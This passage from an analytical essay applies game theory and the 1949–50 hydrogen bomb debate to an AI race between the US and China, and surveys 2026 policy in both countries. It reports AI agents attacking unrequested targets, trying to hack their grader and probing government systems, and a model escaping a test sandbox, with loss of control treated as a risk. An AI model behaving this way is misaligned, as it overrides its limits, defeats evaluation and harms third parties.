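Governments may come to use AI systems for advice about such contests. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose unsafely in 22 and 33 percent of rounds, respectively.

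The individual models also played in a narrower range of ways than the human players did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the human players, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A model that matches the human average may therefore be a poor substitute for a group of people.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may do better, but their choices alone do not show whether they were weighing the risk or reacting to words such as "safe".

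### Players who see different dangers

In all these experiments, the players in a group received the same information about the danger. None of the experiments tested what happens when one player thinks a disaster is likely and another does not. Yoder and Haynes gave players different preferences, hidden from their partners, but their experiment included no threat of disaster.

An experiment by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) came closer. All the groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, but uncertainty about it generally made them less successful. They did especially badly when they also didn't know the odds and had to estimate them, as governments thinking about AI must. Players who have to guess may disagree, but they may also cooperate less simply because they dislike unknown odds, so the result does not isolate the effect of disagreement.

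Other experimenters gave rich and poor players in a climate game different chances of loss. When the poor faced the greater risk, cooperation collapsed because the rich, who had less to fear, paid proportionally less. These players faced different risks rather than merely disagreeing about a shared one. But players who were sceptical about climate change in real life also cooperated less, which suggests that people may bring their own beliefs into the laboratory.

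In a direct test of reversion, experimenters would tell one player that the chance of disaster was 90 percent and the other that it was 10 percent, and vary whether each knew what the other had heard. The test would need a game in which one player cannot make up for another's failure to cooperate. In Milinski's game, if two of the six players thought the chance of loss was only 10 percent and paid nothing, the other four could still reach the target by paying €30 each. Each of the four would keep €10, more than the €4 they could expect if nobody paid. In an AI race, a worried state cannot restrain itself on its rival's behalf, so a single unworried state can do more harm than an unworried player in a climate game.

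## The American hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–1950

In the autumn of 1949 the American government had to guess its rival's beliefs as it decided whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen nuclei and might be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in August, three years earlier than Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had assumed. Nobody in Washington knew whether Soviet scientists were working on a Super, or whether Stalin would hold back if the United States did.

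### Two kinds of renunciation

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its advisory committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present endorsed such an effort, but they disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on Soviet restraint.

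Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the bomb. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide" and thought its dangers outweighed any military advantage. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that an American Super would not deter it from doing so and that the United States could answer a Soviet Super about as effectively with atomic bombs. Their advice therefore did not rest on a guess about Soviet intentions, although Oppenheimer had made one. Galison and Bernstein (1989) recount in *In Any Light* that he told the physicist Luis Alvarez the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, and would not otherwise.

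The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon just as strongly but wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test even without inspectors, and the whole committee agreed that nobody could be sure a design would work without testing it. The committee described the minority's commitment as conditional on the Soviet response, but Fermi and Rabi did not write down what the United States should do if Moscow refused. Galison and Bernstein point out that a conditional renunciation implied America would need the hydrogen bomb if the Soviets had it, and that neither Fermi nor Rabi explained why, even though both thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

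### What the advocates assumed about Moscow

Edward Teller, who had worked on the Super since the war, told his colleagues at Los Alamos that the Soviets were progressing at least as fast as the Americans. If they demonstrated a Super first, he wrote, "our situation will be hopeless". Alvarez and Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, reasoned that the Soviet Union would struggle to match American production of ordinary atomic bombs and so had a strong incentive to concentrate on the Super.

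Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, made the case for the hydrogen bomb in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He argued that moral considerations would not dissuade "a government of atheists", that Soviet work might be well advanced, and that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation. He added that if the United States later changed its mind, Moscow might read the reversal as a statement of hostile intent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and told the defense secretary that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing the weapon.

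These were mostly inferences from Soviet capabilities. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), all five commissioners accepted that Soviet scientists knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb in about the time the United States would need. American officials knew almost nothing about Soviet intentions. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, called American ignorance of Soviet efforts nearly complete and concluded that the laboratory should go as fast as its resources allowed.

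The commissioners opposed the bomb by three to two. One of the three, the physicist Henry Smyth, recommended a public refusal as a gesture of good faith, and added that it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. But being easy to reverse also made a refusal weak evidence of good faith. Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral cuts in the 1980s gave up forces he already had, whereas Truman would have given up a design that might not work.

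The General Advisory Committee's other recommendations would have made the gesture still less convincing. In the same report, the committee called for more work on tactical atomic weapons and for studies of how to produce more bomb material. Soviet leaders would have seen the United States renounce the hydrogen bomb, in which it had no lead, while enlarging an atomic arsenal that was already far ahead of theirs.

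Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two commissioners who favoured the bomb, at first suggested approaching Moscow through secret diplomatic channels and developing it only if that failed. Dean thought agreement unlikely, but his plan would at least have produced a Soviet answer. Strauss left the idea out of his letter to Truman two weeks later.

### Truman's decision

Truman asked three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, which left Acheson with the deciding voice. After hearing Oppenheimer's case, Acheson asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. His objection applies even if the Soviets were afraid of the bomb, because in a stag hunt a frightened state still races if it suspects its rival will.

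On 31 January 1950 the three men, Lilienthal reluctantly, recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he announced that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy. He had not tried the secret approach. A poll around that date found 73 percent in favour of the bomb and 18 percent against, but about half the respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with Moscow first.

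Truman was responding to domestic pressure as well as to his beliefs about Stalin. At least one member of Congress's atomic energy committee had threatened to denounce him publicly unless he approved the project, and Johnson felt that every hour counted. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, his concern about public and congressional opinion, and his respect for Acheson. Unilateral restraint would have hurt Truman politically at home as well as putting the United States at a disadvantage abroad.

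### What came out later

The Soviet programme was already under way. According to *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), Yakov Zeldovich's group had been working since 1946 on a design called the Tube, which came from American plans. A detailed report from the spy Klaus Fuchs in the spring of 1948 led Stalin to increase the effort. That June, a second group under Igor Tamm joined the work, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, soon invented a different design, the Layer Cake.

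Strauss was therefore right that the Soviets had started, but they were far from finishing. *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a history by the American Institute of Physics, explains that the atomic bomb was their highest priority until they tested one in August 1949. Tamm's group was meanwhile studying whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Soviet scientists did not discover until late 1953 that the Tube was a dead end. They tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, but *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, classes it as a large boosted fission bomb, an atomic bomb that gets extra power from some fusion. The Soviet Union first tested a design comparable to the American one in 1955, three years after the United States.

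Sakharov later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, so he had no reason to flatter either government. In a 1989 passage that Gorelik quotes, he sided with Teller. He wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the nuclear project, already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up under any circumstances. In his view, they would have seen an American halt, temporary or permanent, as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on either way, to avoid the trap or exploit the mistake. In his memoirs he also dismissed the agreement that Fermi and Rabi had wanted.

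Sakharov claimed that Soviet leaders wanted the bomb whatever Washington did. The dates support this, since two Soviet groups were working on it well before Truman's decision. He also claimed that American restraint could not have changed their minds, which nobody can check because the United States never tried it. In 1950 Sakharov was a young physicist with no part in Kremlin decisions, and he was judging Stalin's likely reaction some forty years later. His judgement also applies mainly to Stalin, who died in March 1953, although Stalin's successor, Georgi Malenkov, welcomed the test that August.

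American progress did spur the Soviets on. A month after the first American test in November 1952, Beria ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. This fits Oppenheimer's belief that the Soviets would respond to what the United States did, but it does not show that they would have stopped if the United States had held back.

### What would a delay have cost?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, asked in his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what would have happened if the United States had renounced the Super and the Soviet Union had carried on exactly as it did. In this worst plausible case, the Soviet test of August 1953 would have alarmed the United States into starting a large programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested its first hydrogen bomb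 in April 1956, about five months after the Soviet test of 1955. York thought it would probably have been quicker, because it would have had broader support and a stronger scientific base. The United States would still have had its atomic bombs in the meantime.

York's timetable depends on how hard it was to find a design that worked. Teller found the crucial idea in 1951. In a secret assessment the following year, the physicist Hans Bethe called the discovery "largely accidental" and doubted that anything Fuchs had passed on would lead the Soviets to it. Teller replied that he had only slightly modified ideas from a 1946 conference, which Fuchs had attended, and argued for haste because the Soviets might be ahead. But if the idea was easy to find, an American programme that started in 1953 would have found it too, as York's estimate requires. If Bethe was right, the Soviets were less likely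 to find it, but a late American start was riskier. Sakharov found the same idea independently three years after Teller, which suggests that Teller was closer to the truth.

In the spring of 1952, the State Department convened a panel on disarmament that included Oppenheimer, the engineer Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA. *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) records Bush's suggestion that each side promise not to test a hydrogen bomb, a promise the United States could verify without inspecting Soviet territory. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that such a deal would weaken the American position that disarmament must begin with disclosure and inspection. Bush had offered the idea only as an illustration, but the panel went on to propose postponing the first American test to leave room for such an agreement. The government rejected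 the proposal and tested on 1 November.

The same meeting showed how little Washington had learned about Soviet fears. When one panel member asked for evidence of how the Soviets viewed the American arms build-up, Paul Nitze, the State Department's chief planner, could cite only what the Soviets had told their allies. He warned that they might have had their own reasons for saying it.

### How likely did Soviet restraint have to be?

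In the RAND model, a worried state restrains if the chance that its rival will also restrain is at least the trust threshold, *g*/*c*. That formula assumes that a state loses *g* by restraining alone. The Americans of 1949 disagreed mostly about the size of this loss, so it needs its own symbol. Let *L* be what a state loses if it restrains alone instead of joining the race, and let *G* be what it gains from mutual restraint compared with racing alone. The threshold is then *L*/(*L* + *G*).

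Nobody in the debate put numbers on these quantities, but invented numbers show how far apart the positions were. If a Soviet monopoly would be so bad that *L* is nine times *G*, the United States should restrain itself only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the Soviets will too. If York is right that the delay would have been short, *L* might be only a ninth of *G*, and being 10 percent sure would be enough. For the six members of the committee's majority, *L* was zero or less, since they thought America was better off without the Super even if the Soviets had one, so they could recommend an unconditional promise without trusting the Soviets.

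The pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted and the test ban that Bush suggested would both have lowered *L*. A Soviet test would have exposed any cheating and given the United States a signal to start its own programme.

Some advocates, however, might have wanted the bomb even if they had trusted Moscow not to build one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff valued the Super as a deterrent and as an offensive weapon of unmatched power, and did not treat these benefits as dependent on a Soviet bomb. If they preferred an American monopoly to mutual restraint, *G* was negative, and no assurance about Moscow would have changed their advice. Dean's position was closer to a stag hunt, because he wanted to tell the Kremlin that America would rather not develop the weapon.

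If Sakharov was right, the chance of Soviet restraint under Stalin was close to zero, too low to meet even a 10 percent threshold. York could still be right that a failed attempt would have done little harm. Together, their arguments support Dean's secret approach or a postponed test more than permanent renunciation. A Soviet promise would have proved little by itself, but either step could, with some delay, have tested a guess that both camps relied on.

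### Where the comparison with AI fails

Officials in 1949 feared mainly that somebody would use the hydrogen bomb deliberately. Strauss wrote that the danger lay not in the weapon's "physical nature but in human behavior". A country that alone had the bomb could decide not to use it and had little to fear from it, so this fear gave the American government no reason to hold back if it was sure to win the race. Loss of control of AI would harm the state that built it as well as its rivals, so fear of that outcome can give the state a reason to hold back even if it is sure to win.

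In 1942, Teller's first rough calculations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite the light elements in the Earth's crust, but better calculations that summer removed the worry. In 1949 the commissioners warned that as few as ten bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. By late November, according to Strauss, new studies had raised the number to many hundreds. The weapon's opponents and advocates could therefore agree about what it would do and still disagree about Moscow. This makes the case useful for studying how governments judge a rival, but not for estimating how dangerous AI is.

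Unilateral restraint was also safer in 1949 than it might be in an AI race. The United States could retaliate with its stockpile of atomic bombs, and it expected to detect a Soviet test from outside the Soviet Union. A state that fell behind in a race to superintelligence might have no comparable weapon, and its rival could train a dangerous system without producing evidence that aircraft could detect from a distance.

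## What American leaders say and do about the risk

In 2025 and 2026, American leaders have disagreed about how dangerous AI is, whereas those who argued over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 mostly agreed about what the weapon would do and disagreed about Moscow. President Donald Trump has called warnings of AI catastrophe exaggerated, while the heads of several companies that build the most advanced AI have asked to slow down. Anyone in Beijing estimating America's *c*, the loss it expects from catastrophe, has to decide whose views matter and whether to judge them by their words or their actions.

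### Speed first

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump rescinded a Biden-era rule that required AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government. He called the rule overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. That February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, dismissed critics as doomsayers pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI system, recounts both remarks.

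The administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Most of the plan was about removing regulations, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. But it also proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems, and government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks. The administration evidently saw some danger and expected to deal with it while racing.

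Vance was also more cautious in conversation than in speeches. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

### A model that alarmed officials

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed Washington, and the White House came to accept some safety measures. Officials had also been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. One of two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said work on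 the plan had begun before Mythos appeared.

An earlier version of Trump's AI executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, which technology executives and some of his advisers considered too long, CIO Dive reports. Trump abandoned a signing on 21 May, and the White House published a revised order on 2 June, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

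Under the revised order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains that several departments, including defence and homeland security, are to develop classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. Some people involved had wanted the tests to be compulsory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing a source, that Sacks, who by then worked outside the White House, secured the voluntary terms and the 30-day limit.

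So one frightening model changed the policy of an administration that had dismissed warnings for more than a year, which counts against Tan's prediction that "warning shots" will make no difference. But the order deals mainly with cyberattacks, and fear of those affects a race differently from fear of losing control. Early access lets the government look for weaknesses in its own networks and in critical infrastructure. The country that gets such a model first can therefore protect itself first, which is a reason to stay ahead. In the RAND model's terms, this fear raises the racing gain *g*, whereas fear of losing control raises *c*.

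The government's other testing has a similar emphasis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns. An official could take all three seriously and still think the United States is safest when it leads in AI.

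### The call to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026 several industry leaders told the government that the danger included loss of control. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry early that month and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that called for slower progress and gave two reasons for his change of mind.

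One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

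Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not propose to stop training models. Anthropic would first give such evaluators the kind of access its employees have, even if other companies did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

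In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or other dangerous behaviour. Researchers can study such behaviour in the models of 2026, so he now believes even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. He also expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve America's lead.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories made a narrower request, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools pacing would require.

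Some of these people did more than make statements. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, whose reports may be unwelcome. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market flotation until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and that the company had discussed pausing tests, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Musk agreed in a social media post, which required no sacrifice from him.

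The signatories chose to sign, so their number does not show how common their view is among computer scientists. The large survey of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite is better evidence, but it dates from 2023, before the events that changed Amodei's mind. It also covered researchers around the world, and a foreign government cannot learn from it what American officials believe.

### Why critics distrusted the companies

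Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead". In posts quoted by NPR, he said he had not seen what they saw in their labs and would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he told them to stop pretending that they needed permission or that their motives were purely altruistic, since they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

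A company that fears lawsuits still fears that something will go wrong, so Sacks's charge casts doubt on the companies' altruism more than on the danger. It also doesn't address Amodei's point about coordination, because a company may be free to slow down alone but still need the government's help to make an agreement with its competitors.

Fudenberg and Koh report a different objection from the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and Cory Doctorow, a writer who has long criticized the power of technology companies. Both warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. This could be true whether the risk is large or small. A rule that holds every company to the same pace tends to preserve their ranking, so a company in the lead might welcome the rule even if it saw no danger.

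Horowitz's business partner, Marc Andreessen, had made a much stronger claim in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this a form of murder. Anyone who believes that would prefer a race to a slowdown by everyone. Fudenberg and Koh also cite Andreessen, along with Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen, for the argument that anyone who slows down will be overtaken. A reliable agreement to slow down together would address that argument, but not the manifesto's claim that slowing down causes deaths.

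Suspicion about the companies' motives makes it hard for them to pass on what they know. Aumann's theorem applies only if each side believes the other's estimate is sincere, and officials who think a company profits from sounding alarmed have little reason to move towards its estimate. The companies could show officials the evidence instead, and embedded evaluators might make that evidence more believable.

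### How far the government moved

Trump first responded on 13 September, when he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He said the country could have guardrails, but he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins". The same day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium because he said China would overtake the United States. He preferred that technology companies take the lead on safety (NPR reports both men's remarks). On 14 September Trump said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

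Trump went further at the United Nations on 22 September. A UN scientific panel had just warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm, and Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and announced that AI's official name was now "super intelligence". He said the people predicting disaster had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026) points out in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the 2018 UN climate report contained no such prediction.

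Trump's comparison suggests that more warnings from the same people will not persuade him. He rejected this one because of who made it, and did not discuss the evidence, which included the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos had a greater effect on policy, perhaps because officials could see what the model was able to do.

A week later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed safety standards at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies joined the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The standards are voluntary, though they were also called "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026)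 reports that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, so the call for pacing may have helped to bring it about. The government may also have been responding to incidents at its own agencies. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. Trump moved from saying that the country needed only a smart president to endorsing outside audits, but he did not adopt the main proposal, pacing. Audits and board oversight do not by themselves limit how fast a company develops AI.

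The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Earlier in the year, Amodei had asked for binding rules, with technical tests for advanced models similar to the tests the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft.

Congress had done less. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes it as divided and inactive, and considers major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Some Democrats welcomed the June order as a "course correction" but pointed out that the administration had previously rejected parts of it. In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome. According to an industry expert quoted in CPO Magazine, that proposal had not become law by the time of the June order. With Anthropic's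 support, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring AI companies to be more open about risk.

Trump signed another order on 29 September, making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that agencies are to use the term, or "SI", in official communications. In Washington it now covers ordinary chatbots too, so an official who uses it does not necessarily share researchers' fear of losing control.

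### Which game do these views imply?

American politicians' most common argument against slowing down is that China would get ahead. This is weak evidence of which game they are in, because a state in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock would rather race than hold back alone. A state that was sure of its rival's restraint would hold back only in a stag hunt, and American leaders have seldom said publicly whether they would do so.

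| Who | Publicly stated view | Games it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The danger is exaggerated and the winner of the race wins everything | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| Vance, in May 2025 | A pause is hard to judge because China might not join | Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma |
| Johnson | A moratorium would let China overtake | All three |
| Amodei | Everyone should slow down, with verification | Stag hunt |
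| Andreessen | Slowing AI costs lives | Deadlock |

Sacks's position is unclear. If he sincerely supports a company's decision to slow down, he does not think restraint is harmful in itself. But he may have been calling the companies' bluff.

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" matters as much as his doubts about the danger. If winning is worth 300 and losing is worth nothing in the RAND model, and a country that restrains alone still has a 30 percent chance of winning, the racing gain is 0.2 × 300 = 60. A president with this view would be in a prisoner's dilemma even if he put *c* at 40, as the worried state did in the earlier example. He would get 170 from racing alone, 150 from mutual restraint and 110 from a mutual race. Persuading him that AI was dangerous would not be enough to make him restrain voluntarily, but he would have reason to sign a treaty that also bound China.

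In deadlock he would refuse even that treaty. Trump's speech at the United Nations could be read this way, although he may have objected to international bodies more than to restraint. His other statements fit a prisoner's dilemma slightly better. He and Johnson both cited China as a reason not to slow down, which they would not need if they thought slowing down was harmful whatever China did. This evidence is weak, because competition with China is a persuasive argument in American politics and politicians may use it whatever their real reasons.

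The leader–laggard model of Roussel and colleagues suggests that a leading state that opposes a unilateral pause may still support a joint one, because it needs much less fear of AI to pause when its rival does than to pause alone. American officials who think their country is ahead could therefore reject a moratorium of the kind Johnson described but accept a verified agreement, without becoming more afraid of AI.

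All these models also give each state a single estimate of the danger. In the United States, the people with the highest public estimates run the laboratories, while those who can make treaties have expressed less concern. If the leading companies slowed down together, the country would be showing restraint under a president who did not believe in it. But the president's estimate still matters, because each company fears its own rivals and Amodei thinks the companies need the government's help to coordinate.

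### A government that can change its mind

America's type has already changed with an election. Biden introduced the safety-test requirement in October 2023, and it lasted less than 15 months. Trump's policy shifted between May and June 2026, after an argument among advisers. Sacks kept his influence after leaving the White House staff. Trump must leave office in January 2029, and his successor could be much more worried about AI than he is, or even less worried.

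Even if the Chinese government believed Trump was in a prisoner's dilemma, it would still have to ask how long an American promise would last. Executive orders and voluntary accords are the easiest commitments to abandon. Patell and Guest note that promises can fail when the officials who made them leave, and Trump ended Biden's AI rule with one signature on his first day in office. A law or treaty would last longer, but either would need approval from Congress, which has so far failed to agree.

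The Biden administration set up the government's process for testing models, and officials below Trump have kept it under a new name and built on it. Both administrations have therefore accepted that the government should examine powerful models for some dangers. The officials who run these tests may also become an independent source of warnings, which a future president could find harder to dismiss than an essay by an AI company's chief executive.

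### How Beijing might read the record

A Chinese official who relied only on Trump's public statements, leaving aside his meetings with Xi Jinping, would probably conclude that Washington was unworried. But a worried government may sound calm to get better terms in a negotiation or to avoid frightening investors.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on such judgements. Suppose the official starts by giving a 50 percent chance that Washington is worried. He thinks an unworried president would have a 90 percent chance of talking as Trump has, and a worried one a 45 percent chance. After he hears the speeches, his estimate falls to 33 percent. If he also thinks a worried government is one and a half times as likely as an unworried one to endorse the September accord, his estimate then rises to 43 percent. With a trust threshold of 40 percent, China would race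 based on the speeches alone, but might hold back after the accord if it was sure that a worried Washington would do the same.

A reader in Beijing could find the companies' appeals sincere, since some of the people behind them made real sacrifices. He could also suspect a trap, because Amodei promises that pacing can preserve America's lead and puts authoritarian governments last in his plan. Sakharov thought Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness, and a suspicious reader could see a slowdown organized by American companies the same way. The change of vocabulary may add to the suspicion, since a routine federal document about leading the world in "Super Intelligence" could look, in translation, like a declared plan to build the most dangerous kind of AI first.

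Binding limits on the speed of development would be much stronger evidence that American leaders fear a catastrophe, because a government that thought the danger was small would have little reason to impose them on its own companies during a race. Turning the September accord into law would be weaker evidence, since audits alone would not necessarily slow anyone down.

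## What Chinese leaders say and do about the risk

Since 2024, Chinese regulators have written about loss of control over AI, but in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American warnings about AI as fearmongering. An American official estimating China's *c*, the loss China expects from catastrophe, would have to decide which of these statements to believe.

A speech by Xi Jinping has the most authority, but it commits him to little. Other officials borrow his phrases, so a minister who repeats that AI must stay under human control adds little new evidence. Wording that Xi has not used is more informative. Laws and standards are better evidence if they make companies do something expensive, though how much they show depends on which danger the expense is meant to prevent. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, shows what officials can safely discuss, which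 may go well beyond what the government plans to do. A minister tends to write about the dangers that his own ministry handles. Laboratory leaders understand the technology best, but they can't sign treaties and are often addressing investors.

There seems to be no public survey of Chinese officials' views on loss of control. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers covered many countries, so it does not show what these officials think.

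### Xi's speech and the rules

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how governance could keep up, according to Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He also compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can gallop a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily.

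*强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, explains that making AI controllable does not mean shackling its development. Xi therefore endorsed control without accepting that it might slow development. He also spent much of the speech on other subjects, including training places for developing countries. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* took the speech mainly as a defence of open AI models.

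Chinese regulators have described the danger in more detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces their warnings to a safety framework published in September 2024. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The regulators published the first framework two years before American companies called for "pacing the frontier", so they weren't responding to that call.

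These frameworks are guidance. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, has more legal force but is less specific about AI. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026) quotes the law's new AI clause, under which the state will support algorithms and computing power and improve risk monitoring and safety supervision. Network operators that neglect their security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious. In September the Supreme People's Court added guidance on AI disputes, including those over faked faces and voices.

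Rules for AI agents come closer to addressing the fear of losing control of AI. Guidelines issued in May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law, and in November the government announced a plan to speed up AI legislation. None of the existing rules limits how fast a laboratory may develop more capable models.

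A ChinaTalk writer also noted that Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a powerful model, without any apparent close scrutiny from regulators. Reuters reports that in August the model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, which would reduce companies' sales. But such limits would mainly keep useful tools away from foreigners, and a model could still escape its developers in China.

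### What the security minister fears

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In an April 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, he listed six threats to the country: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) recounts that he was struck by the use of AI to identify targets and support decisions in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) interprets the essay as a sign that Beijing fears AI could change the balance of power.

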